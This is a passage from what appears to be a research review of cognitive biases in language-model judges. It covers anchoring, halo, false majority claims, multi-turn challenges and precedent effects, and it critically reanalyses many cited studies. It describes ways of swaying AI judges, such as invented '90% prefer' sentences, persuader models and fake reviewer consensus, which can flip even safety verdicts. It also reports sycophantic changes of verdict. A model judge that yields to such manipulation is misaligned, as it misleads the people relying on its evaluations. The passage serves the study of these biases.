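In a second test, Stureborg and colleagues varied the position in which GPT-3.5 rated coherence among the other qualities. Its rank correlation with expert ratings was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 second, 0.359 third and 0.368 fourth. This is better evidence that earlier ratings interfere, because the effect of a general impression wouldn't depend on the order, but the differences are small.

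Later work found larger effects of order. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six open models rate stories on six criteria and summaries on four, varying the order of the criteria. The order affected the scores in 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The average gap between a criterion's best and worst position was 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and the largest gap was 0.80. The judges wrote only scores, so no reasoning about one criterion could carry over to the next. But reordering the criteria changes the instructions as well as the earlier scores. A cleaner test would change only one score in the judge's own output.

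Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested twelve judges on student essays and measured halo as the correlation that remains between sub-scores after accounting for the essay's overall quality and the judge's severity. Rating each dimension in a separate call halved this correlation. The remaining correlation can't come from earlier scores, because the separate calls didn't contain any. Removing earlier scores may explain the drop, but separate calls also remove the other criteria from the prompt.

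By this measure, there was no credible evidence that the LLM judges showed more halo than trained human raters. Sunkavalli's first comparison suggested that they did, but people and models had rated different essays under different scoring rules, and the result reversed when both rated the same material. The large gap that Stureborg and colleagues found may therefore be partly due to their model, or to comparing raw correlations, which include real differences in overall quality.

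How much this matters depends on what the scores are for. Rao and Callison-Burch had three recent judges rate each criterion separately, to avoid halo, and then repeated the test with the whole rubric in one prompt. Their main conclusions about the judges' accuracy stayed the same. Halo matters more to a teacher who wants to tell a pupil that an essay is well argued but badly organized, because it blurs that distinction.

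### Numerical anchoring outside judging

Researchers have also tested language models on estimation questions like the ones Tversky and Kahneman gave to people. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) used 62 forecasting questions on topics such as share prices and the weather. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answered each question with a low and with a high anchor, 30 times each.

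The pull was strongest when the anchor came from a supposed expert. One question asked for the temperature at a beer festival in Ottawa and gave an expert's forecast of either 60 or 76 degrees Fahrenheit. GPT-4o's average answers under the two forecasts were 15.3 degrees apart, nearly the full 16-degree difference between the forecasts. All three models shifted their answers toward the expert's figure on all twelve questions of this kind.

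Lou and Sun also calculated an anchoring index, which divides the difference between the median answers by the difference between the anchors. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means the answers were as far apart as the anchors. The average was 0.45 for GPT-4, compared with 0.61 for people who answered the same questions in an earlier study.

The effect on judges seems to be weaker. The random scores in the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues averaged about 2. If a response would otherwise score 4.5, the average drop of 0.25 covers a tenth of the distance to the anchor, and Claude's drop covers a little over a quarter. The comparison is rough, because the index compares two anchors and the drop compares an anchor with none. But a weaker effect makes sense. The prompt doesn't contain next Sunday's temperature, so an expert's forecast is useful evidence, whereas a judge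 can read the whole response and has less reason to rely on someone else's number.

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) included numbers unrelated to the question. On 60 questions, the model first said whether the answer was higher or lower than some value, then gave an estimate. On another 40, the prompt opened with an irrelevant statement, such as where a slot machine had stopped, then asked for a quantity such as a pelican's weight. A question counted as anchored if the change in answers was both statistically significant and large enough.

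By this standard, the eleven models anchored on 22% to 61% of the questions, with the lowest rates for the two reasoning models. Irrelevant numbers had less effect on most of the larger models. GPT-4o anchored on 37% of the first kind of question and 13% of the second. The 13% figure may overstate anchoring, because Huang and colleagues counted any sufficiently large change from the original answer, whether or not it went toward the irrelevant number. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) measured shifts in the probabilities that six open models assign to possible answers. It also found mostly positive anchoring effects, which varied widely between models.

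These studies make it plausible that a number in the prompt can move a judge's score, but they don't reliably predict which judges it will move. Three of the models that Huang and colleagues tested were also judges in the study by Kapetanovic and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B anchored on 35% of the estimation questions, but its scores as a judge did not shift. DeepSeek-R1 anchored on 25% of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B on 40%, yet their scores as judges fell by similar amounts, 0.27 and 0.23 respectively.

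### What follows for pairs

No published experiment seems to have attached earlier scores to the responses in a pairwise comparison. The pointwise results suggest what might happen, at least when someone scores two responses separately and compares the scores.

If both responses have an earlier score and it lowers both judgments equally, the shift cancels out, but it doesn't if only one response has an earlier score. Going by the averages, a revised draft with a low earlier score would have to be about 0.4 points better than a new response to get the same score from GPT-4.1, and about 0.7 points better with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. With Llama-3.1-8B, the earlier score would make no difference.

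When the two responses carry different scores, such as 1.5 and 3.5, the outcome depends on whether the judge reacts to a score's value or only to its presence. Preiss and Yang's results suggest that the value matters, at least when the prompt tells the judge to rely on the score. In a small follow-up by Kapetanovic and colleagues on one text, GPT-4.1 reacted to the presence of an earlier score but hardly to its value. In that case, most of the shift would cancel between the two responses.

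A judge that sees both responses in one prompt might pick whichever has the higher earlier score without assessing either, or treat a missing score as a good or bad sign. An experiment would have to include versions with a score on only the first response, only the second, both, and neither, and repeat each version with the order of the responses swapped.

Some pairwise prompts have the judge score one response before the other, so it sees its first score when it gives the second. One prompt in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) has the judge explain its comparison, then rate Response A and then Response B from 1 to 9. If the first rating pulls the second toward it, the gap between them shrinks, but the order can't reverse unless B's rating moves past A's. For example, suppose A deserves a 7 and B a 6. If B's rating moves 60% of the way toward A's,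 it becomes 6.6, which rounds to 7, and the judge reports a tie. A contrast effect would instead widen the gap, and could turn two equally good responses into a win for one of them if the judge had a reason to look for a difference.

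## Experiments that tell the judge which response others prefer

To measure how much claims about what others prefer sway a judge, researchers add a sentence such as "90% of people believe Response A is better" to a pairwise prompt and compare the verdict with the one the judge gives without it. The claim is usually invented. Most papers call the effect bandwagon bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) points out that tests like this, which refer to responses by label, don't apply to a reward model that scores each response alone.

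The results also depend on which response the sentence names. If it names one at random, a judge that always follows the sentence will still keep about half its verdicts, because those already matched the sentence. If it always names the response the judge had rejected, the same judge will keep none.

### The first tests

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, had 16 models compare answers to 50 questions. Their benchmark, CoBBLEr, labels the two answers "System Star" and "System Square" and shows each pair in both orders. For the bandwagon test, they added a fake statistic, such as "85% believe that System Star is better", and counted how often the judge picked the system named in the statistic. Choosing at random would give a score of 25%. Ten of the 16 judges scored above 70%, while human crowdworkers scored 47% in a similar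 test.

In two other versions, the sentence said that 0% of people preferred the named system, or gave an irrelevant fact, such as that System Star likes oranges and apples:

| Judge | "85% prefer it" | "0% prefer it" | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 86% | 0% | 6% |
| Cohere | 82% | 0% | 14% |
| WizardLM | 76% | 27% | 27% |
| Baize | 82% | 32% | 24% |
| InstructGPT | 85% | 56% | 54% |
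| Alpaca | 75% | 52% | 81% |
| Vicuna | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ChatGPT and Cohere evidently responded to the sentence's content. Vicuna picked the named system about four times in five regardless of that content, so its 81% is not evidence that it follows majorities. Koo and colleagues suggest that Vicuna reacted to the phrase about people's beliefs rather than the number, but the result with the irrelevant fact suggests that mentioning the system was enough to influence its choice.

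GPT-4's scores of zero are harder to interpret because Koo and colleagues counted how often the judge chose the named system, not how often it changed an earlier verdict. If the sentence named the same answer in both orders, a judge that ignored it should have picked that answer about half the time, and a zero would mean GPT-4 went against the stated majority. If the sentence named the other answer after the swap, zero is the ideal score. The low scores of some weaker models, such as LLaMA, mean little because those models often failed to return a valid verdict.

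*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CALM, a benchmark that covers twelve biases. Its bandwagon test uses 150 response pairs from preference datasets. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after adding a sentence that says a majority prefers one response. The consistency rate is the share that stay the same when the judge is rerun on the original prompt.

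| Judge | Consistency rate | Robustness rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 79.1% | 13.4 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 69.0% | 19.4 |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.4% | 71.0% | 19.4 |
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 68.8% | 21.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 63.8% | 21.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 61.0% | 30.5 |

The difference is a better measure of the effect than the robustness rate, since 7% to 14% of the verdicts changed even without a sentence saying which response the majority preferred. Claude 3.5 resisted most of CALM's other biases better than the other models did, but it changed the most verdicts here. A robustness rate doesn't show whether the verdicts changed in favor of the response the sentence named, although a difference this large would be hard to explain if they hadn't.

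Ye and colleagues also varied the stated majority from 60% to 90%, which made little difference. Koo and colleagues got similar scores for most judges when they picked the percentage at random between 50 and 85. If a judge treated the stated majority as evidence, a very large majority should influence it more than a narrow one.

### False majorities on preference and factual questions

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, always attributed the majority's support to a wrong answer, so they could measure how much accuracy the judges lost. They used four datasets of human preference labels and four sets of factual questions with ten options each, from MMLU-Pro. Two of the five judges were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1 and R1-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to reason like R1. The next table averages accuracy over the four sets of each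 kind:

| Judge | Preference, no claim | Preference, false claim | Factual, no claim | Factual, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 65.8% | 65.5% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.8% | 37.3% | 55.3% | 55.8% |
| R1-70B | 67.5% | 39.8% | 55.3% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.3% | 38.8% | 63.8% | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.3% | 49.8% | 83.0% | 80.8% |

On preference questions, the false claim left three judges well below the 50% they would have got by tossing a coin. On factual questions, it hardly mattered. (For both reasoning models, the history results are identical to the psychology results in every column, which looks like a copying error. Leaving out history wouldn't change the pattern.)

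Llama did worse on the factual questions than on the preferences, yet its score on the factual questions didn't drop, so it can't simply have known the answers. That weakens the obvious explanation for the difference, which is that a judge can check a fact, while a preference leaves more room for other people's opinions. The formats also differ. Choosing among ten options is more like taking an exam than comparing two responses, and a judge that abandons the right option may end up with any of nine wrong ones.

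When the false support came from an authority, average accuracy fell by 11 to 17 points on the four factual sets, but didn't fall by more than a point on any preference set. Judges' resistance to false majorities on factual questions may therefore depend more on how they weigh popular opinion than on their ability to check facts.

Stable accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. GPT-4o gave the same answer to only 37% of the chemistry questions after the false claim, although its accuracy fell by 10 points. Most of those changes were probably noise, because only 37% to 42% of its answers stayed the same after an irrelevant sentence, too.

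### Whether reasoning makes a judge more robust

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-R1 lost less accuracy than DeepSeek-V3 on all four preference datasets, and R1-70B lost less than Llama 3.3 on three of the four. These results suggest that reasoning models are more robust than others on preference questions, although Wang and colleagues conclude that they are not. Other factors evidently matter too, since GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, lost the least accuracy of all.

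In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested the same small model, Qwen3 4B, with and without its "thinking" mode. They used 1,000 response pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and added the claim that 90% of people believed one of the two assistants was better. The judge kept 86.6% of its verdicts without thinking and 91.8% with it.

They concluded that thinking makes a judge more resistant to majority claims, but in their tests it mostly made the judge steadier in general. When they tested an irrelevant sentence about an assistant volunteering at an animal shelter, the judge kept 89.2% of its verdicts without thinking and 93.8% with it. Compared with that sentence, the majority claim changed an extra 2.6% of verdicts without thinking and 2.0% with it.

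The effect is much smaller than the one Wang and colleagues found, for several possible reasons. The majority claim could name either response, so it sometimes supported the verdict the judge would have given anyway. The judge was also a quite different model, and the tasks included safety and reasoning problems, where it may have had firmer grounds for its choice. When the judge answered without thinking, 84.5% of its verdicts on the reasoning problems stayed the same after the majority claim was added, and 84.4% after an irrelevant sentence was added. On the hard chat questions, the shares were 79.2% and 84.1%. Because all the comparisons were pairwise, these results are better evidence than the MMLU-Pro results that majority claims have less influence where an answer can be checked.

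### Panels and debates

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether several judges can correct one another's mistakes, using CALM's majority sentence on pairs from MT-Bench and from CALM's preference data. In the debates, a judge scores both responses, a critic responds, and the judge may then revise its scores, for up to three rounds. The instructions encourage the critic to disagree, and every agent sees the majority sentence.

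After one round of debate, the judge's verdicts with and without the sentence agreed less often than before, in all nine pairings of judge and critic and on both datasets. Agreement fell by an average of 4 points on MT-Bench and 5 on CALM's data. Further rounds recovered some of the loss in some pairings, but agreement ended higher than before the debate in only two of the 18 results.

Ma and colleagues interpret this as debate amplifying bias. A simpler possibility is that debate makes verdicts less stable. They didn't measure how often two debates on the same prompt would reach different verdicts when neither included the majority sentence. Consistency also fell after the first round for the other three biases they tested, as it would if debate added randomness. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) controls for this with a matched condition that asks the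 reviewers again with their peers silent.

The other arrangement was a meta-judge, which reads verdicts from a pool of judges and either selects one or writes its own. With all four judges in the pool, GPT-4o-mini's consistency on MT-Bench rose from 74.6% to 77.7% when it wrote its own verdict, but Llama 3.3's fell from 78.3% to 73.1%. The lack of a reliable gain isn't surprising, because a panel averages out mistakes that differ between its members, and here the same sentence biased every member in the same direction. A panel in which only one judge received the sentence might do better, but Ma and colleagues didn't test one.

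### Challenges over several turns

*Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, tests newer models, though these were no longer the latest by the end of 2026. The nine judges include GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Judging is pointwise, so a judge either classifies a single item, for example as safe or unsafe, or rates it from 1 to 5. A user then disputes the judge's first verdict for ten turns, whether or not it was right.

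The mildest challenge asks the judge whether it is sure. Stronger ones give an argument for the opposite verdict, attribute such an argument to an expert with 15 years of experience, or report that three independent reviewers all disagree, with an argument from each. Another version mixes these tactics. In the last, a second language model reads the conversation and writes each challenge to fit. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed:

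| Challenge | Two categories, turn 1 | Two categories, turn 10 | Five-point scale, turn 1 | Five-point scale, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| One argument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Expert with argument | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Three reviewers with arguments | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Mixed tactics | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
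| Adaptive persuader | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

For comparison, trivial changes such as repeating the prompt or adding a random string changed 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge.

Attributing an argument to an expert made it barely more persuasive. Three unanimous reviewers had a much larger effect, and on the first turn they changed more verdicts than the adaptive persuader did. But the reviewers gave three arguments instead of one, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from their consensus. Presenting the same three arguments without the reviewers would help separate the two. The judge's first verdict also stays in the conversation, which may have made the judge harder to sway than one that sees the majority's view before deciding.

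Graded scales seem more robust at first, partly because a rating generally had to move by at least two points to count as changed. A shift from 4 to 3 didn't count, although the same weakening might have flipped a safe-or-unsafe verdict. Graded verdicts also drifted over the ten turns, and under pressure from the three reviewers they were changing almost as often as two-category verdicts by the end. Changes between two categories tended toward the stricter verdict, such as "unsafe", while changes on the five-point scale tended toward the more lenient one.

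The researchers deliberately chose difficult items. On an unfiltered sample from one safety dataset, the three reviewers changed 16.3% of two-category verdicts, compared with 29.0% on the difficult sample. They were also more likely to change verdicts on which the nine judges had initially disagreed. Both results fit an influence of constant strength, which has the most effect on close cases.

Reasoning was again associated with more stable verdicts. The three judges run with reasoning on, Grok-4.1 Reasoning and the two Gemini models, kept the most verdicts. Grok-4.1 Reasoning kept an average of 81% across the six kinds of challenge, compared with 65% for the ordinary Grok-4.1. GPT-5 kept only 42%, but its reasoning was switched off, so that figure may not reflect how it performs in normal use.

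Of the verdicts that changed, 56% to 63% moved away from the correct label under the scripted challenges, and 70% did under the adaptive persuader. *Jagged Judges* attributes this to sycophancy overpowering accurate reassessment, but the percentages alone don't establish that. Suppose a judge starts with 75 correct verdicts and 25 wrong ones, then changes 12 of the correct ones and 8 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy falls from 75% to 71%, and 60% of its changes are for the worse. Yet it changed 32% of its wrong verdicts and only 16% of its correct ones, so it recognised its mistakes better than a judge that changed verdicts at random. A challenge that always opposes the judge is wrong whenever the judge is right, so a fairly accurate judge will lose accuracy by yielding to such challenges unless it is very selective.

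### When deference is reasonable

A true report of what most people prefer is evidence about which response is better. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that A is the better response, and then learns that a majority of reviewers chose B. If such majorities are right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, the report should lower the log-odds that A is better by ln 3, or about 1.1. That chance falls to 33%, and the judge should switch to B. A judge that started at 88% should end at 71% and still choose A.

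This is the constant push g from the extended Bradley–Terry formula. A judge can therefore respond sensibly to a majority without reassessing either response, but the size of the push should fit the quality of the evidence. The early judges did badly by that standard. Vicuna treated 0% support much like 85%, and CALM's judges reacted about equally to 60% and 90%.

A judge should give reports of majority opinion more weight on some tasks than on others. In a preference dataset, the correct answer is by definition the one people preferred, so a truthful "90% of people prefer B" would almost be enough to identify it. In maths, the same claim would be much weaker evidence than a check of the working. The judges tested by Wang and colleagues lost a lot of accuracy on preferences and little on facts. A sensible judge that believed the claim would behave in roughly this way, but believing such claims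 also makes a judge easy to manipulate.

These experiments can't show whether deference would help when the majority is real. Wang and colleagues always made the claim about the majority false, and *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) attaches it to the worse response. In the test by Jayarao and colleagues, the claim can name either response, so a judge gains nothing by following it unless which response it names is related to quality. A fairer test would use real vote counts, including cases where the majority was wrong, and check whether the judge became more accurate and gave larger majorities more weight.

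The nearest evidence comes from models that answer questions themselves. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) measured harmful and beneficial revisions separately after a model had seen six simulated peers' answers, and found that the model was easier to mislead than to correct. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* reports a similar imbalance. It scored how far answers endorsed a falsehood on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.14 to 0.09 when all the peers were correct, and rose from 0.14 to 0.33 when all were wrong. Part of the imbalance arises because a score of 0.14 has little room to fall.

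A model might also conform for reasons unrelated to evidence. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) uses social psychology's distinction between informational influence, where a person treats others' views as evidence, and normative influence, where a person agrees with others to fit in. Only informational influence gives a judge a reason to change its verdict.

Resisting the majority is not always an improvement. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports, from a survey of earlier work, that step-by-step reasoning makes models less likely to accept a consensus, whether it is wrong or correct. A reasoning judge that resists false majorities may therefore just be giving less weight to all majorities.

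## Experiments with earlier turns and past cases

Suppose a judge has just given 5s to five excellent explanations of the shirt problem, and the sixth is decent but skips a step. The earlier 5s could pull its score up, or the excellent explanations could make it look poor by comparison. Experiments have found shifts in both directions. Unlike a previous score or a majority's preference, the earlier material in most of these experiments concerns other items, so it may have no bearing on the one being judged. All the experiments except one at the end are pointwise, and the items are mostly documents, comments or customers' requests rather than models' responses.

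### Documents judged after strong or weak ones

People who build search engines test them with relevance labels, which record how well a document answers a query. Human assessors often label many documents in a row. In a 2013 experiment by Falk Scholer and colleagues, assessors who began with poor documents rated later ones more highly. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect threshold priming and tests whether LLM judges show it when they score several documents in one prompt.

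They took ten queries, such as how long a flea's life cycle is, from a collection in which people had scored short passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (highly relevant). Each batch opened with either four passages that people had scored 0 or four that they had scored 3. Both versions then continued with the same four passages, all with a human score of 2. The researchers made 20 such pairs of batches for every query, and repeated the test with eight opening passages and eight middling ones. The table shows the judges' average scores for the middling passages:

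| Judge | After 4 highly relevant | After 4 irrelevant | Difference | Difference with 8 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.37 | 1.86 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 | 1.08 | 1.67 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.68 | 2.07 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.65 | 2.04 | 0.39 | −0.05 |

With the shorter batches, all four judges gave the same passages lower scores after highly relevant ones, which is a contrast effect. Longer batches strengthened the effect in the two OpenAI models, weakened it in the smaller Llama, and slightly reversed it in the larger Llama, though the reversal is barely distinguishable from chance. The effect also varied by query. For the query about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, GPT-4 scored the middling passages higher after four relevant ones (1.37) than after four irrelevant ones (1.21).

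The experiment had no batch without opening passages, so it can't show whether the good passages lowered the later scores or the poor ones raised them. When the judge scored the fifth passage, its output also contained its scores for the first four, which were presumably high for the good passages and low for the poor ones. If those scores drew the next one toward them, the passages themselves must have had a stronger effect in the opposite direction.

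All four models are now old. In *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) used the same design with GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models, but measured only the size of the difference, not its direction.

### Texts and verdicts in the same batch

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tried to separate the influence of the other items from the influence of the verdicts on those items. They had five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judge 2,000 items per task in batches of 25. One task was to rate how harmful a social media comment was, another to grade a student's short answer, and a third to guess how many stars a reviewer had given.

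Putting the items into new random batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions on harm and grading. Trivial edits, such as renaming the items or rewording the instruction, changed at most 4% to 8%, depending on the judge and task. On star ratings, where the models were usually right, new batches changed only 3% to 4% of the decisions.

Xie and Alanwar separated the influence of the judge's earlier verdicts from that of the other items' texts. They stopped the judge just before its verdict on one item, then replaced either the verdicts it had already written or the texts of the other items with those from a different batch. On harm and grading, replacing the verdicts changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing the texts changed 9% to 26%.

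Both the earlier texts and the earlier verdicts affect the judge's decisions, but these figures count changes in either direction, so they don't show whether the judge moved toward the earlier verdicts or away from them. Some of the changes may also have come from the mismatch created by replacing only the texts or only the verdicts. In seven of the ten combinations of judge and task, replacing both together changed fewer decisions than replacing either one alone.

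Average accuracy can hide changes like these. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2026) compared screening studies for a literature review one at a time with screening them in batches. In one review, batching raised the F2 score, a measure that rewards finding the relevant studies, from 0.37 to 0.46. But it also moved 101 studies from "exclude" to "include", and only 29 of them should have been included.

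### A history of "yes" or "no"

In a conversation with many earlier turns, the judge's context includes a series of earlier verdicts. In *AMEL* ("accumulated message effects on LLM judgments"), Temkit (2026) tested whether the balance of "yes" and "no" in that series affects the next answer.

Twelve models answered three kinds of question: whether some code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was a healthy choice. Each kind had 21 test items. Each item appeared either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 turns about other items, with the answers to those turns already filled in. Those answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Each combination ran ten times, for about 84,000 calls.

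The answers in the histories were correct, so a history with mostly "no" answers also contained mostly bad code, rude comments or unhealthy meals. The content of the earlier items therefore changed along with the verdicts, as in the threshold priming experiment.

On average, the histories shifted answers by about five percentage points. The most common answer differed from the one without a history in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. Without a history, the models gave the same answer in about 97% of repeated runs, so random variation probably explains only a small part of these differences. The small models GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B shifted by 12 to 13 points, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 shifted by about 4. Histories of fifty turns had no more effect than histories of five.

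Models' answers shifted more on items where they were already undecided. Temkit's bias score, which measures this shift, averaged −0.041 on items where the model had given the same answer in every run without a history, and −0.135 on items where its answers had been most divided. Temkit describes the effect as about twice as large on the uncertain items in standard deviations, but it was more than three times as large in percentage points. A constant shift in the log-odds would produce this pattern.

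The direction of the shift is less clear. Temkit concludes that a history pulls the model toward its own prevailing answer, and that "no" pulls harder than "yes". But the bias score is defined so that a positive value means a shift toward the prevailing answer, and the average is −0.054. (For evenly split histories, the definition treats "no" as the prevailing answer.) The two readings give very different results:

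| Earlier answers | Average bias score | By the stated definition | As Temkit interprets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | "yes" rises by 11 points | "no" rises by 11 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | "yes" rises by 5 points | "yes" rises by 5 points |
| Evenly split | −0.101 | "yes" rises by 10 points | "no" rises by 10 points |

Temkit's examples follow the stated definition. One forum comment was "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" GPT-4.1 Nano called it inappropriate in all ten runs without a history and appropriate in all ten after a history of mostly "no", for a score of −1. A follow-up on two models' token probabilities also found that both kinds of history made "yes" more likely.

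If the definition holds throughout the data, every kind of history made the models more likely to answer "yes", and histories of mostly "no" did so the most. On individual items, histories of mostly "no" shifted answers 1.52 times as much as histories of mostly "yes". On this reading, the larger shift was away from "no", not toward it.

AMEL is an example of contrast if we follow the definition, under which models said "yes" about 6 points less often after a "yes" history than after a "no" history. Under Temkit's interpretation, they said "yes" about 17 points more often, which would make it an example of assimilation. Temkit has released the data, so counting the "yes" answers after each history would settle the question.

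Another follow-up suggests that, at least for code review, the presence of earlier judgments mattered more than their content. For GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, the average score was −0.39 after 50 turns of mostly "no" and about −0.38 after 50 evenly split turns. When the earlier turns were trivia questions, such as the capital of France, the scores were only −0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano and −0.18 for Llama. This would help explain why 50 turns had no more effect than five. It would also explain why the position of Temkit's five "no"-heavy turns among 45 balanced ones made no difference, since the balanced turns alone produced nearly the whole shift.

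Unparsed answers add to the uncertainty about the effect's size. Temkit's program couldn't extract a "yes" or "no" from 7% of the responses, mostly because Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6 gave long, conditional answers. The standardised effect of −0.17 would shrink to −0.025 if every missing answer had been the one that most weakens the result, and grow to −0.32 if every one had been the opposite. Neither extreme is likely, and leaving out Opus hardly changed the result.

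### Past decisions and past facts

AMEL and the threshold priming experiment changed the earlier items and their verdicts together, whereas Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed them separately in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. Their models saw three past cases, then decided whether to approve customers' requests under a written policy. Each past case included its facts and, in some conditions, a recorded decision, which the researchers call its label.

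One customer asked for a refund for a co-operative game on Steam, an online game shop. The customer had bought it nine days earlier and played for three hours before an update removed the advertised co-op mode. The policy guarantees refunds within 14 days of purchase and under two hours of play, and leaves other requests to the reviewer's discretion. Without past cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the main model in the study, approved the request in one of six tries. It approved the request in none of six tries when three similar past cases were labelled "deny", and in all six when the same cases were labelled "approve".

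The main experiment used 65 such requests under paraphrases of nine real policies, including Airbnb's refund rules and the US tax authority's rules on penalty relief. One of the researchers wrote 310 candidates, and DeepSeek decided each four times. The 65 were the ones it both approved and denied at least once, so they were close calls for that model.

For every request, the same researcher wrote six near-copies by changing one to five details. Under the policy, three of them deserved approval and three deserved denial. In the Steam example, the three that deserved approval differed from the request only in having a playing time under two hours. The model saw one of these sets of three, with all labels "approve", all labels "deny" or no labels, so in some conditions the labels contradicted the facts.

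DeepSeek approved the following shares of requests, with six tries per request in each condition:

| Facts of the past cases | Labelled "deny" | No labels | Labelled "approve" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support approval | 5.6% | 33.1% | 44.1% |
| Support denial | 28.7% | 59.2% | 73.6% |

Changing the labels from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by 38.5 points in the first row and 44.9 in the second, an average of 41.7 (interval 31.3 to 52.0). The facts stayed the same, so they can't explain this assimilation.

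The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. Without labels, approval of the request was 26.2 points lower after cases that deserved approval than after cases that deserved denial (interval 12.8 to 40.0). The difference was in the same direction under all nine policies. Because the request was identical in every condition, this is a contrast effect.

When facts and labels agree, as they usually would in a well-kept archive, the two effects partly cancel. DeepSeek's approval rate was 44.1% after three correctly approved cases and 28.7% after three correctly denied ones, a net assimilation effect of only about 15 points. Both rates are below the 55.1% it approved without any past cases, so a company that added correctly approved cases to the prompt to make the model more generous could end up with fewer approvals.

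Other models showed the label effect too. On the same requests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had a label effect of 32.7 points and a facts effect of −21.0. On a separate set of invented policies, the label effect was 53.7 points for DeepSeek, 31.2 for Luna and 30.9 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The researchers didn't measure the facts effect for Haiku, so the evidence for contrast comes only from DeepSeek and Luna.

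Letting DeepSeek reason before it answered reduced the label effect on the invented policies from 55.1 points to 37.5. Reasoning also cut approval without past cases from 54% to 25%. Many of these requests may therefore no longer have been close calls, which may partly explain the smaller effect.

### Whether the facts effect is a correction

The past cases may have led DeepSeek to take into account a fact it had otherwise missed. In the Steam example, including three customers who had all played for under two hours could make the model more likely to use the fact that this customer had played for three hours. If the facts effect were only a correction of this kind, it should lower approval mainly for requests that ought to be denied.

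Three human annotators therefore used the written policy to decide 40 of the 65 requests, without seeing any past cases. They agreed to approve 19 and deny 20, and found that one lacked the necessary information. The facts effect was −24.6 points on requests they approved and −23.3 on those they denied.

The comparison is too small to show that the two effects are equal, as the difference between them is −1.2 points with an interval from −25.2 to 23.5. But the interval for the effect on requests that people approved, from −40.4 to −10.5, excludes zero. The strong past cases moved DeepSeek away from the human answer on these requests, so correction may explain some of the facts effect, but not all of it.

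Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the rest. The model may compare the request with the strong cases and penalize it for lacking something they have, even where the policy doesn't require it. Or strong cases may raise the model's standard for approval regardless of what the request lacks. Distinguishing the two explanations would require strong cases that qualify for approval under a different rule from the one the request comes close to meeting. Only four of the 65 requests had a suitable set, too few for a test.

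Most of the contrast came from the strong cases. Unlabelled cases that deserved approval lowered approval by 22.3 points compared with a search that returned no past cases. Cases that deserved denial raised it by 6.7 points, which could be chance. If relevance judgments work the same way, the gap in the threshold priming experiment came more from good passages lowering later scores than from poor passages raising them.

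### When the past cases belong to another request

The past cases so far were near-copies of the request, so a recorded decision on them was almost a decision on the request itself. In a further run, DeepSeek saw either these near-copies or the near-copies of another request under the same policy:

| Past cases | Label effect | Facts effect |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of the request | +42.7 | −29.0 |
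| Near-copies of another request | +9.0 | −22.3 |

The label effect fell by almost four fifths, and its interval now reached zero. The facts effect fell only slightly, and that drop could easily be due to chance.

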